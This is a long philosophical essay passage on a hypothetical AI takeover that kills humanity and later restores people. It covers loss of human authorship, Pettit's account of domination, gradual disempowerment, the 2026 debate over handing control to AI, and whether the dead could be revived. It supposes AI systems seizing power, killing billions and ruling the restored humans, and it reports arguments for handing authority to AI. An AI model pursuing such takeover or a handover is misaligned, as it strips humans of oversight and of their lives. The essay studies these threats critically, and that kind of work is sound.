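The dictionary-maker's daughter could have chosen to leave the book in a drawer. A takeover ends such choices for everyone, in parliaments as well as families. Some people think this would be a grave loss even if nobody died and the AIs ruled well, because they care about who shapes the future as well as how pleasant it is to live in.

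Authorship has three parts. People have *present control* if they decide what happens now, *lasting influence* if their choices shape what comes later, and *independence* if they can choose without anyone's permission. A prisoner who writes an influential book has lasting influence but almost no present control. A teenager whose parents let him run the house for a weekend has present control but no independence.

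Suppose that the ten thousand children grow up and the successors let them elect a council to govern the habitat and the continent around it. The council decides what the schools teach and whether to dam the river, so humans have present control again, at least over one continent. This does nothing for the people who spent twenty years watching the oceans heat and couldn't turn the machines off. After the last of them died, there were no humans left to overrule, so for four centuries nobody went without a say. (It would be a mistake to conclude that machines take less control from people by killing them than by ruling them. Killing someone takes away every choice she would have made.)

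Humans regain lasting influence only from that point on. The council can plant a forest that will stand for a thousand years, but it inherits a world the machines arranged, and it can't reverse everything they did. If they launched a probe at a tenth of the speed of light just after the last human died, it would be more than 40 light-years away when the council first met, and a radio order to turn back would take at least 44 years to reach it.

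The dead also lost influence. People who wrote a constitution before the takeover had meant it to guide later generations. If the children adopted it, its drafters would shape the future after all, but only after four centuries in which their decisions had no effect.

Independence is the hardest thing to give back, because the council meets only with the successors' permission. Before the successors thawed the first genome, they alone decided whether there would be any humans.

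### A kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has explained why needing permission matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two examples that make it hard to accept the common view that we are free to the extent that nobody interferes with us. In the first, a slave has a well-meaning master who mostly leaves him alone, and over the years the slave gets better at keeping the master in a good mood. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave is fairly free and getting freer. In the second, a colony neglected by its empire wins independence and sets up a government that interferes in people's lives more than the empire did. By the same measure, the colonists have lost freedom.

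Pettit thinks we are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in [our] affairs on an arbitrary basis", whether or not they use it. He calls this uncontrolled power "domination". *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces the word to *dominatio*, the Roman term for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master.

He gave Persuasion an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to having a boss, even a kindly one. Joseph Priestley wrote at the time that a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

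The council in the habitat is in much the same position. Even if the successors haven't overruled it in two hundred years, they could dissolve it tomorrow, and nobody could stop them. Its members know this, so they never propose a law they think the successors would dislike, and the successors never have to interfere. Kinder successors would not solve the problem, since on Pettit's view the aim is to reduce a master's power, and kindness leaves that power intact.

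Some critics reply that what we really want is security against interference. Successors so reliably good that they would interfere only once in a million years would keep humans safer than any human constitution has. Pettit answers that how people get their security matters, and that someone with an exceptionally benevolent master still has a master. This won't persuade anyone who cares only about safety. But a grown woman whose father could lawfully cancel any of her decisions has a complaint that isn't about the risk of his doing so, and she has it even if he never does.

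Critics also point out that dependence can be good for us. Small children are usually better off under their parents' power, and so are the first babies in the habitat, who need someone to feed them. But parents' power over a child normally ends when she grows up, and they don't get to choose the date. If the successors decide when humanity is mature enough to govern itself, they can keep treating it as a child for as long as they like.

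### What would end the dependence

Someone can hold power over us without dominating us if we control that power. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink, but she controls his power to do so because she gave it to him and can end the arrangement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what it takes to control power. On the first, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about must reliably constrain the power, even if circumstances change. On the second, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Suppose two equally strong groups of machines sign a treaty to protect the habitat, and each would punish the other for breaking it. The treaty might satisfy the first account while the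 balance held, but it would not satisfy the second, because the humans have no part in enforcing it and the two groups could agree to end it.

The restored humans could become less dependent by producing their own food and energy, but that would not protect them from an attack. Ordinary citizens are also far weaker than their government, but they have some protection because its soldiers and officials are human and can refuse orders. The restored humans would lack that protection because the successors' army has no human members. To be independent, they would probably need AI systems that answered to them and were strong enough to resist the successors.

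Suppose the successors helped build such systems and could no longer overpower them. Humans would then owe their freedom to the successors' decision but would no longer depend on them. Similarly, a freed slave may owe her freedom to her former master's decision, but she stops depending on him once the courts would protect her against him. Humans can therefore regain their independence, but only if the successors give up the power to reverse their decision.

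### Choosing how other people begin

Even if restored humans were independent, they would have begun as someone else's project. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a similar worry in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) about parents who might one day enhance their children's genes. He thought that a woman who learned that her parents had designed her to be musical might struggle to see herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can challenge her upbringing and reject her parents' religion, but she can't reject her genes in the same way. Habermas also thought it damaged equality between people if one person designed another who could never do the same in return. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, because we can assume that the child would agree.

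The successors would make far more choices for the children than any parent does. They would choose which ten thousand genomes to use from the archive, and might leave out those they associated with aggression. They would also choose the children's first language, the contents of the libraries, and the location and size of the habitat.

The standard reply is that nobody chooses her own origins. The dictionary-maker didn't choose her genes, her grandmother's language or the century she lived in, but she was still the author of her life. Habermas could answer that those were matters of chance, whereas the children would be carrying out somebody's plan. But ordinary parents also make plans when they choose each other and when they choose schools and religions for their children, and the children often grow up to do something other than what was planned.

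If chance is what matters, the successors could choose the genomes at random. They could also give the children the complete archive, so that the children could criticize and replace the culture they grew up in. This would address much of Habermas's worry, though someone would still have to decide where to build the habitat.

The reply about origins works less well if the successors stay in charge. Human parents disagree, so no single plan shapes a whole generation, and their power fades as they age. The successors would choose for every human alive, and they might still be in charge a thousand years later. If they kept every account of a slave revolt or a colony winning independence out of the libraries, the children might live contentedly under the machines without ever encountering the idea that they could object.

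### What the Baltic states got back

Some countries have lost control of their future and recovered it. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them that August. It ruled them for the next half-century, apart from about three years of German occupation. Lithuania declared independence on 11 March 1990, Latvia on 4 May 1990 and Estonia on 20 August 1991.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all said that they were restoring the states of 1918 rather than founding new ones. They argued that the Soviet annexation had been illegal, so those states had never ceased to exist in law. In April 1990, Moscow passed a law with a slow procedure for republics that wanted to leave the Soviet Union. The Baltic governments refused to use it because, on their account, they had never joined.

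The Baltic states recovered a great deal. The Soviet Union recognized their independence in September 1991, and Russia withdrew its troops from Lithuania in 1993 and from Estonia and Latvia in 1994. Latvia reinstated its 1922 constitution. Families reclaimed farms and houses, and Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to everyone who had been a citizen in 1940 and to their descendants.

Independence in 1991 couldn't undo what had happened to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania since 1940. In March 1949, the Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries within days, and many died in Siberia. A woman who was 20 in 1940 was 71 by the time Moscow recognized her country again, and had spent her working life under a government she hadn't chosen. Soviet decisions also continued to affect the countries after independence. Lithuania inherited a nuclear power station of the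 same general type as Chernobyl, and did not shut down its last reactor until the end of 2009. Estonia and Latvia had to decide what to do about the hundreds of thousands of people who had settled there in Soviet times and did not automatically become citizens.

A restoration after extinction would be much harder to describe as continuity. In 1991, some Estonians still remembered the old republic, and many more had heard about it from their parents. Exiles had also preserved the state's legal existence. The diplomat Ernst Jaakson was able to represent Estonia in New York throughout the occupation because the United States never recognized the annexation. In the habitat, nobody would have lost a country, and no foreign government would have continued to recognize it. The children could find Latvia's constitution in the library and declare the republic restored. They might even claim citizenship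 by descent from the people whose genomes they carried, but only a court that the successors allowed could hear the case.

The Baltic states also restored themselves. They declared independence without Moscow's permission, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius while trying to stop them. Their success depended on courage and on the weakness of a collapsing Soviet Union, whereas the successors in the habitat would be as strong as ever.

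### Whether humanity was ever an author

A critic could argue that it is odd to mourn humanity's authorship of its future because humanity never acted as an author. Nobody decided to have the Industrial Revolution. Wars and markets have produced results that hardly anyone wanted, and for most of history most people had no vote and little say in how they were governed. On this view, a takeover would replace one process that nobody controls with another.

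People can shape something together without a common plan, though, as English speakers shaped English. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people influence whole societies in a similar way. Some of this influence is deliberate, as when people vote or join a boycott, but the paper argues that much of it exists because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work. Companies make coffee for people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because they do useful work. Rulers want taxes, so they have reason to educate future taxpayers.

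Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and it can't treat them or their families too badly, because they might refuse orders or join a coup. Medieval peasants had very little influence, but their lords would have gone hungry without them. Successors whose machines do all the work don't need people in this way.

Kulveit and colleagues think that companies and governments might replace people one job at a time, because those that refused would fall behind. Their argument does not assume that AI systems would plot to seize power. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while losing influence over where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. The paper compares relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever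 but have little power within modern states.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair point about how quickly people might lose influence, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why they had any.

If that explanation is right, the members of the council in the habitat would have votes but no leverage, because the successors would need nothing from them. Kulveit and colleagues mention that states living mainly on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't rely on taxing them. The restored humans would be in a weaker position than those citizens, since even an oil state usually needs people to guard its wells.

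### Control passes to every new generation

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that every generation loses control to the next, and that people who fear losing control to AI should notice this. Our descendants will have values that we would find strange, just as our ancestors would find ours strange. Hanson regards advanced AI systems as a kind of descendant, and thinks much of the fear of them is a fear of change.

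In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses a similar comparison to argue for handing most important decisions to AI. The argument is that if our values are going to change anyway, there is no special objection to AI systems changing them. The alternative would be to lock in today's values, and we wouldn't thank the ancient Egyptians if they had locked in theirs for us.

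This is a good argument against the view that authorship means keeping the future as we would like it. But authorship can also mean that each generation gets a turn, and we can hope that our great-grandchildren will run their own lives without hoping that they will agree with us. Old people lose control to the young after having had some themselves. A takeover ends the turns, and the children in the habitat, who would have been next, get one only if the successors allow it.

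Generations also overlap. Parents bring up the people who will replace them and argue with them for decades, and the young need their elders' help for much of that time. Hanson could reply that humans have brought up AI systems too, since these systems learn from human writing. That is partly true, and it might make AI successors more like us than any alien would be. But human heirs have human bodies. However strange their politics, they will need clean water and breathable air, so even the worst of them have some reason to keep the Earth habitable. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of protection.

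The comparison with generations also leaves out force. Nobody objects to a daughter inheriting the farm when her mother retires, but the prospect of inheriting it would not excuse her for locking her mother in the cellar and taking the deeds.

### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of several AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should ever hand control to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. They reportedly reason that once AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say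 people should use if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. The article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

Executives at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

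Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

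Nobody running these companies publicly defended a handover. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry expect one anyway. He called this the "silent consensus" in a lecture he later published as an essay giving his own views. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects the view, and notes that AI has put fewer people out of work than those who hold it would have predicted. He admits he could be wrong if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

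Other writers doubt that the companies have an alternative to a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record, but knows of no plan except not building superintelligence that would avoid a handover without being at least as bad. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

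Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it may not last. If AI systems design the drugs, write the software and run the power grid, a government that wants to change course will have to ask them what is possible. In the scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody votes to let AI govern and politicians still officially make the decisions, but they rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

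### Whether humanity could choose to hand over control

Some people defend a deliberate handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

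If every adult on Earth voted after ten years of debate, and 80% chose to let a superintelligent AI run the world forever, this would be the largest decision humanity had ever made. In one sense humanity would be exercising authorship of its future, but it would be doing so for the last time.

John Stuart Mill discussed the similar case of a man who sells himself into slavery in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that we should normally leave people alone because they are entitled to run their own lives, but that this gives us no reason to enforce a contract by which a man gives up running his life altogether. We respect other choices that people can't take back, such as having a child, but a new mother can still make many decisions about her life.

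A handover that people could reverse would be more like Andrea's arrangement with Bob. Humanity might let AI systems run hospitals, courts and armies for centuries and remain the author of its future, so long as it could take back control. Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to electing representatives, which is a fair comparison if people can later replace the AI systems as voters can replace representatives.

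Keeping that possibility real is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it. After three generations, there might be nobody who could run a power grid or perform an operation. People would still have the legal right to stop using the machines, but doing so would leave hospitals without surgeons.

It is also unclear who could consent on humanity's behalf. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly would judge a handover better than a few executives would. But the losing side in a democracy accepts defeat partly because it may win the next vote. If 20% voted against a permanent handover and it went ahead, they would never get another chance.

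People not yet born would have no vote either. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation should bind the next. He calculated from life expectancy tables that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. A handover to an AI on Jefferson's terms would lapse every 19 years unless people renewed it. Few defenders of a benevolent AI ruler seem to have this in mind, though a truly benevolent ruler might accept it.

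Bentham's Bulldog suggests a less dramatic route, in which people give political rights to AI systems that are conscious or otherwise matter morally. Digital minds might eventually outnumber humans so heavily that they would make nearly all the decisions. The essay argues that this would disenfranchise fewer beings than keeping humans in charge, and that humans could keep control of the solar system as part of a bargain. It also argues that democracy is plausibly valuable only as a means to good decisions.

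Giving each human and each digital mind an equal share of control is harder to object to than a godlike ruler, because nobody would obviously dominate anyone. A single vote already has almost no influence in a country the size of India. But Indian voters can form a majority with people who live much as they do, whereas humans would be a permanent minority among minds with quite different needs. They could be free citizens in Pettit's sense and still have no real influence over their own future. The bargain over the solar system would help only if humans had some way to enforce it.

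If humanity had chosen its successors and then died out, a later restoration would have less to make up for, because nobody would have taken the future from those people against their will. The choice would make much less difference to the children in the habitat, who would need the machines' permission to hold another vote even though their predecessors had voted for the machines to succeed them.

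## Whether the people who died could themselves be brought back

Giving the children a vote would not help the people who died in the takeover. Only revival could, and it affects how many lives stay lost more than anything else does. If the successors could revive all 8.3 billion people, the takeover would only have interrupted their lives, and they would live the 370 billion life-years it took from them at a later date. Without revival, those years would be lost however kindly the successors behaved.

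Revival would work only if enough of a person remained for someone to rebuild her, and neuroscientists can investigate whether enough remains. The person who woke up would also have to be her rather than someone just like her. No experiment could settle which of the two had woken up, because both would say the same things.

### One woman, rebuilt after 500 years

Suppose the machines scanned every molecule of the dictionary-maker's body just before they killed her. Five hundred years later, a century after the first babies in the habitat, they build a body exactly like hers out of new matter. The woman who wakes up remembers her children's names and wants to know what has happened to her notes. Is she the dictionary-maker?

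On a *bodily view*, the woman in the habitat is not the dictionary-maker. A person lasts only as long as a particular living body, or at least its brain, and the dictionary-maker's body rotted centuries ago. The woman is a new person who mistakes someone else's life for her own past. This view fits how we identify people in real life, and it allows that each of us was once a foetus with no memories. It has more trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons put Ann's brain into Beth's head, most people would say that Ann had a new body. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that those who think we are simply living organisms usually have to say that Beth has a new brain.

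On a *psychological view*, a person lasts as long as her mental life continues in the right way. Memory alone can't be the test, because an old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, even though the lawyer remembered it. Most supporters therefore rely on chains of connections, in which someone's beliefs, memories and intentions at one time largely cause the ones she has later. The woman in the habitat has her memories because the dictionary-maker had them and they were copied through the scan. Supporters disagree about whether that is the right kind of cause. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person could move from one brain to another if a machine copied her mental states across, and Peter Unger disagreed. If Shoemaker was right, the woman in the habitat is the dictionary-maker.

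Other philosophers think that survival is a *further fact*, beyond any continuity of body or mind. A soul is the best-known candidate. On this view, the woman in the habitat either is or is not the dictionary-maker, but nobody could find out which, since she would believe she was in either case. Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, allowed that we might have had souls of this kind but saw no good evidence that we do. If we do have them, successors with perfect records could re-create everyone who died but could never learn whether any of the original people had survived.

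The answers also depend on what the successors build.

| What the successors do | Bodily view | Psychological view | Further-fact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair her own preserved brain and restart it | She survives, if keeping the brain is enough | She survives | She probably survives, but nobody could check |
| Build a new body and brain from a scan | She is dead, and this is a replica | She survives, if a scan is the right kind of cause | Nobody could tell |
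| Run the scan as a computer program | She is dead | She survives, if a scan is the right kind of cause and the program is conscious | Nobody could tell |

The program in the last row would have to be conscious, because otherwise nobody would wake up. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She keeps behaving as before and never reports a change. It is hard to believe that her experience disappears with one particular chip, or that it slowly fades while she insists everything looks as colourful as ever. Chalmers concludes that a good enough computer copy of a brain would be conscious. People who think only living tissue can have experiences reject this.

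### Two copies

The successors could use the same scan twice. One woman wakes up on Monday with the dictionary-maker's memories, and another wakes up with them on Friday in a different building. They can't both be the dictionary-maker, because they are two different people.

Many supporters of the psychological view add the condition that someone survives only if nobody else has an equal claim to be her. The dictionary-maker would then come back to life on Monday and die again on Friday, when a machine across the road produced a second woman with an equal claim, even though nobody had touched the first. David Lewis proposed instead that if there will be two women, there were two all along, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. That avoids the second death, but it makes the number of people who sat in the dictionary-maker's kitchen depend on what machines did five centuries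 later.

Chalmers uses the same problem to argue that an upload is only a copy. If a machine scanned a man called Dave without harming him, Dave would go on with his life, and the program would seem to be a copy. It would be strange if killing Dave turned the copy into him. But Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months. He doesn't seem to die in any of those months. If he can survive this, he can presumably survive the same replacement over an hour or a few seconds, and it is hard to see why doing it all at once should be fatal.

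These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to do it. He is fairly confident only about the gradual method, which the successors could not use on the dead without first getting the dead people's brains working again.

Some people think the puzzle comes from treating a person as a thing. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that each of us is a pattern, because the matter in our bodies keeps changing while we carry on. But identical twins who matched down to the last molecule would share a pattern, and if someone shot one of them, that twin would be dead even though the other was alive. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading a mind is possible only if minds are abstract, so that one person could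 have many instances, as a book has many copies. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity rule this out because they treat a mind as a particular thing. If people were like books, the dictionary-maker would arguably still have existed while her scan sat in the archive, even if nobody ever opened it.

### Parfit's reason for not minding who wakes up

Parfit thought that the question of who wakes up matters much less than it seems. He imagines surgeons replacing some share of his cells with exact duplicates. He survives if they replace none, and many people would say he is dead if they replace all of them at once. But it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could make the difference between life and death, so in some cases there is no answer to whether he survives.

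On Parfit's view, someone who knows what body the woman in the habitat has, what she remembers and how she came to remember it already knows everything that happened. Whether to call her the dictionary-maker is a question about words, just as someone who knows where every tree on a hill stands learns nothing new about the hill from hearing that the trees are a copse. Parfit thought we have reason to want someone in the future to have the right psychological connections to us, and that it isn't important whether she counts as the same person.

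Parfit (1987) describes a case close to the dictionary-maker's. A scanner makes a replica of him without harming him, and he learns that he is about to die. His replica reassures him that it will look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit says this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, a faithful rebuilding would give the dictionary-maker nearly everything that matters in surviving. It would also bring back words she had never written down.

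Mark Johnston objects to the step from "identity consists in other facts" to "only those other facts can matter". He argues that the other facts might matter because they add up to someone's survival. He also points out that if everything consists of particles, and the position of a particle has no importance in itself, the same reasoning would show that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he means only cases like the copse, where the larger fact is a new description of facts we already have. The particle case is different, because knowing how all the particles in a person's body move, and what our words mean, would not tell us everything relevant about him.

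That is a good answer to the charge of nihilism, but Parfit is asking what each of us should want for herself. The dictionary-maker also wants her own children back, and if love is for a particular child, being told that the question is only about words won't satisfy her.

### How philosophers have voted

The 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers included a question about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a copy elsewhere from new matter. The dictionary-maker's case is the same except for the 500-year wait. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that she dies. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%. Supporters of a bodily view favoured death by 70% to 12%, and those who believed in a further fact did so by 47% to 33%.

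In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers in 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. The sample was much broader, so the difference from the earlier survey doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. About a thousand of them also answered a question about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of these, 27% thought the person would survive and 54% thought she would die.

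Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of the gap, since only 39% accepted that any future AI systems would be conscious. Successors who wanted to treat the dead well but weren't sure which theory was true would have a reason to build bodies for them instead of running them as software, though repairing the original brain would be even better.

### What a preserved brain keeps

Surgery provides fairly good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity in the brain, which stops soon after the heart does. For some operations, surgeons cool a patient until this activity stops, and patients wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, also cites avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. It warns that short-term memory probably does depend on continuing activity. Someone who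 died in a takeover and was later revived might therefore lose the memory of the last few minutes before death.

There is some evidence from animals that a learned behaviour can survive freezing. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which tiny worms learned a behaviour, were frozen, and still showed it after scientists revived them. Nobody has independently repeated these experiments, and the worm has only about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

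The best-tested way to preserve the structure of a large brain is *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published it in 2015, and Fight Aging!'s *21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016) reprints their summary. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels of rabbit and pig brains. Over several hours, they raised the concentration of ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, to 65%. They then cooled the brains to −135°C, where the treated tissue turns to a kind of glass without forming the ice crystals that would tear cells apart.

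McIntyre and Fahy later warmed the brains and looked at them under electron microscopes. In both species they could easily trace the fine branches of the neurons, and the synapses, where neurons connect, were crisp. The method won a prize for a rabbit brain in 2016 and another for a whole pig brain in 2018. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the pig-brain prize required a method that could keep the connections intact for centuries.

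These tests showed that the brain's wiring survives, but they didn't show that memories do. They didn't include any attempt to revive a pig, because the chemical that holds the proteins in place also stops them working. The obvious way to bring back someone preserved like this would be to scan her brain and build something new, but on a bodily view that would not save her. Successors who could repair a chemically fixed brain molecule by molecule might avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to do that.

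### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Respondents agreed much less on how much detail one would have to record to read a memory from a brain. One puzzle is that in mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the tiny spines that receive signals vanish in the cold and grow back in the same places on warming, so the position of the spines alone can't explain how memories are stored.

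The neuroscientists surveyed gave a median probability of 41% that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Decoding one memory is much easier than bringing back a person. They gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain could in theory be enough to make a *whole brain emulation*, a computer copy that behaves just as the original brain would. This rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that individual's brain cells during life.

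They also gave dates for the first emulation of each species.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and some called their own answers wild speculation. Respondents also had to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly. The memory specialists thought decoding memories was less likely, with a median estimate of 30% against 50% for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

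Brain mapping has progressed quickly, though the brains are small. Researchers published the wiring of the worm in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 a large American project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. A wiring diagram is also far from a working mind. Neuroscientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still don't expect an emulation until about 2045. A computer model built from the fly's wiring partly reproduced how flies feed, but feeding is instinctive in all flies, and nobody has recovered what a particular fly had learned. In 2026, supporters of brain preservation still described uploading a fly as something that might happen soon.

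The dates matter less for a restoration than for people hoping to live forever, because machines that had taken over the world could wait 500 years and would probably be much better at neuroscience than we are. But they couldn't recover information that no longer existed.

### Brains, records and people who left neither

Several hundred people have had their brains or bodies preserved in the hope of revival, which is fewer than one for every ten million people alive. Many had been dead for hours before they were preserved, so their brains may have deteriorated badly. If the AIs stored people's brain states before killing them, which Soares thought plausible, the successors could at least try to revive almost everyone.

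Otherwise they would have only records for most of the dead. Chalmers discusses rebuilding a mind from medical scans, DNA, recordings, writings and the testimony of friends. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to recover much of a mind from these, because there are limits on how a human mind can be put together. If it rebuilt Einstein, an optimist about uploading could say that Einstein had woken from a long coma.

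Many different people would fit the same records. Suppose the successors have the dictionary-maker's letters, her drafts as far as M and thousands of hours of video, and that these establish everything about her except 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether she had forgiven her father. If any combination of answers is possible, more than a billion different women (2³⁰) would fit the evidence. The successors could build any one of them, but couldn't tell whether she was the right one. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, so in reality they would have to guess far more than 30 facts.

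The woman the machines built might even have a word for the skin on boiled milk, but they would have invented it to suit the sounds of the language. She would sincerely remember hearing it in her grandmother's kitchen, and nobody could correct her, because the only two people who knew the real word are dead.

Supporters of the psychological view can discount this memory because it doesn't come from anything that happened to the dictionary-maker, so it doesn't connect the new woman to her. The memories that come from her letters do connect them. People survive forgetting most of their childhood, so perhaps a rebuilt person with gaps and a few errors could still be the same person. Parfit imagined a series of cases that began with himself and ended with a replica of Greta Garbo, with small changes to mind and body at each step. A careful reconstruction from records might fall somewhere in the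 middle, where he thought there was no answer to whether the resulting person is the original, but where that person has some of what matters in survival.

Some people leave almost no record of themselves. A herder who never owned a phone might appear only as a name in a tax register. The successors could make a man with that name and give him invented memories of goats and a wife, but they would be creating a new person and lying to him about his past. The dictionary-maker's younger child, who was one year old, left some photographs and a genome. A baby grown from that genome would be the child's twin. A psychological view of identity offers little help, because a one-year-old has so few lasting memories or plans to copy. Reviving either the child or the herder would require a preserved brain or something equally detailed.

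### Preservation as insurance

In 2026, some advocates of brain preservation began to recommend it as insurance in case AI goes wrong. (At least one of them was writing for a company that sells the procedure.)

They argue that preserving people who die during a delay would weaken Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early, because some of them might later be revived and benefit from its cures. Doctors in one survey typically estimated a 25% chance of reviving a well-preserved patient. If that estimate is right and doctors preserved everyone who died, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of universal death by about 0.56 percentage points to be good for existing people, compared with 0.75 without preservation. The gain is useful but modest, and it would require preservation on a scale that nobody has attempted.

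They also suggest that preserved people might outlast a takeover. Stored brains cost very little to keep, and an AI might want them for their historical interest or to trade with aliens. Chemically fixed brains could reportedly last in Arctic permafrost, so they might survive even if the power grid and the company storing them collapsed.

An AI that takes the Earth apart for materials will also take the vaults where preserved brains are stored. At least one supporter of brain preservation accepts that it makes little difference if everyone is certain to die this way. Preservation would also be hard to organize during a catastrophe. Even if the killing took twenty years, doctors would have to preserve more than a million people a day to reach everyone, and each brain takes hours to preserve.

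Being revived might also turn out badly. Successors who can revive someone can also experiment on her, and she would have no one to appeal to. One company offers to cremate clients' remains if events the clients specified in advance occur. This would work only if its staff could still act at that point, and a competent takeover might prevent them. Clients would also have to decide which futures were worse than death while knowing little about any of them.

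It isn't clear how such insurance would affect people's behavior before a takeover. Supporters hope that people who expect to see the distant future will be more patient about AI. But drivers sometimes take more risks when they feel safer, and a company that wanted to hurry could tell the public there was now a backup. That would be a poor excuse, because hardly anyone has the backup and more than half of philosophers think uploading it would not save the person.

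### What a revived person would still have lost

In the best case, the woman who wakes up is the dictionary-maker who died, and her children are in the next room.

She may have lost no years of life. She had 45 left and can have them now, perhaps with many more to follow. She didn't suffer during the five centuries, and she would have been dead for most of them anyway. But she can't have the particular 45 years she was expecting, in which she would have argued with her brother about the farm and gone to a friend's wedding. If the successors couldn't revive the brother or the friend, years in the habitat are a poor substitute.

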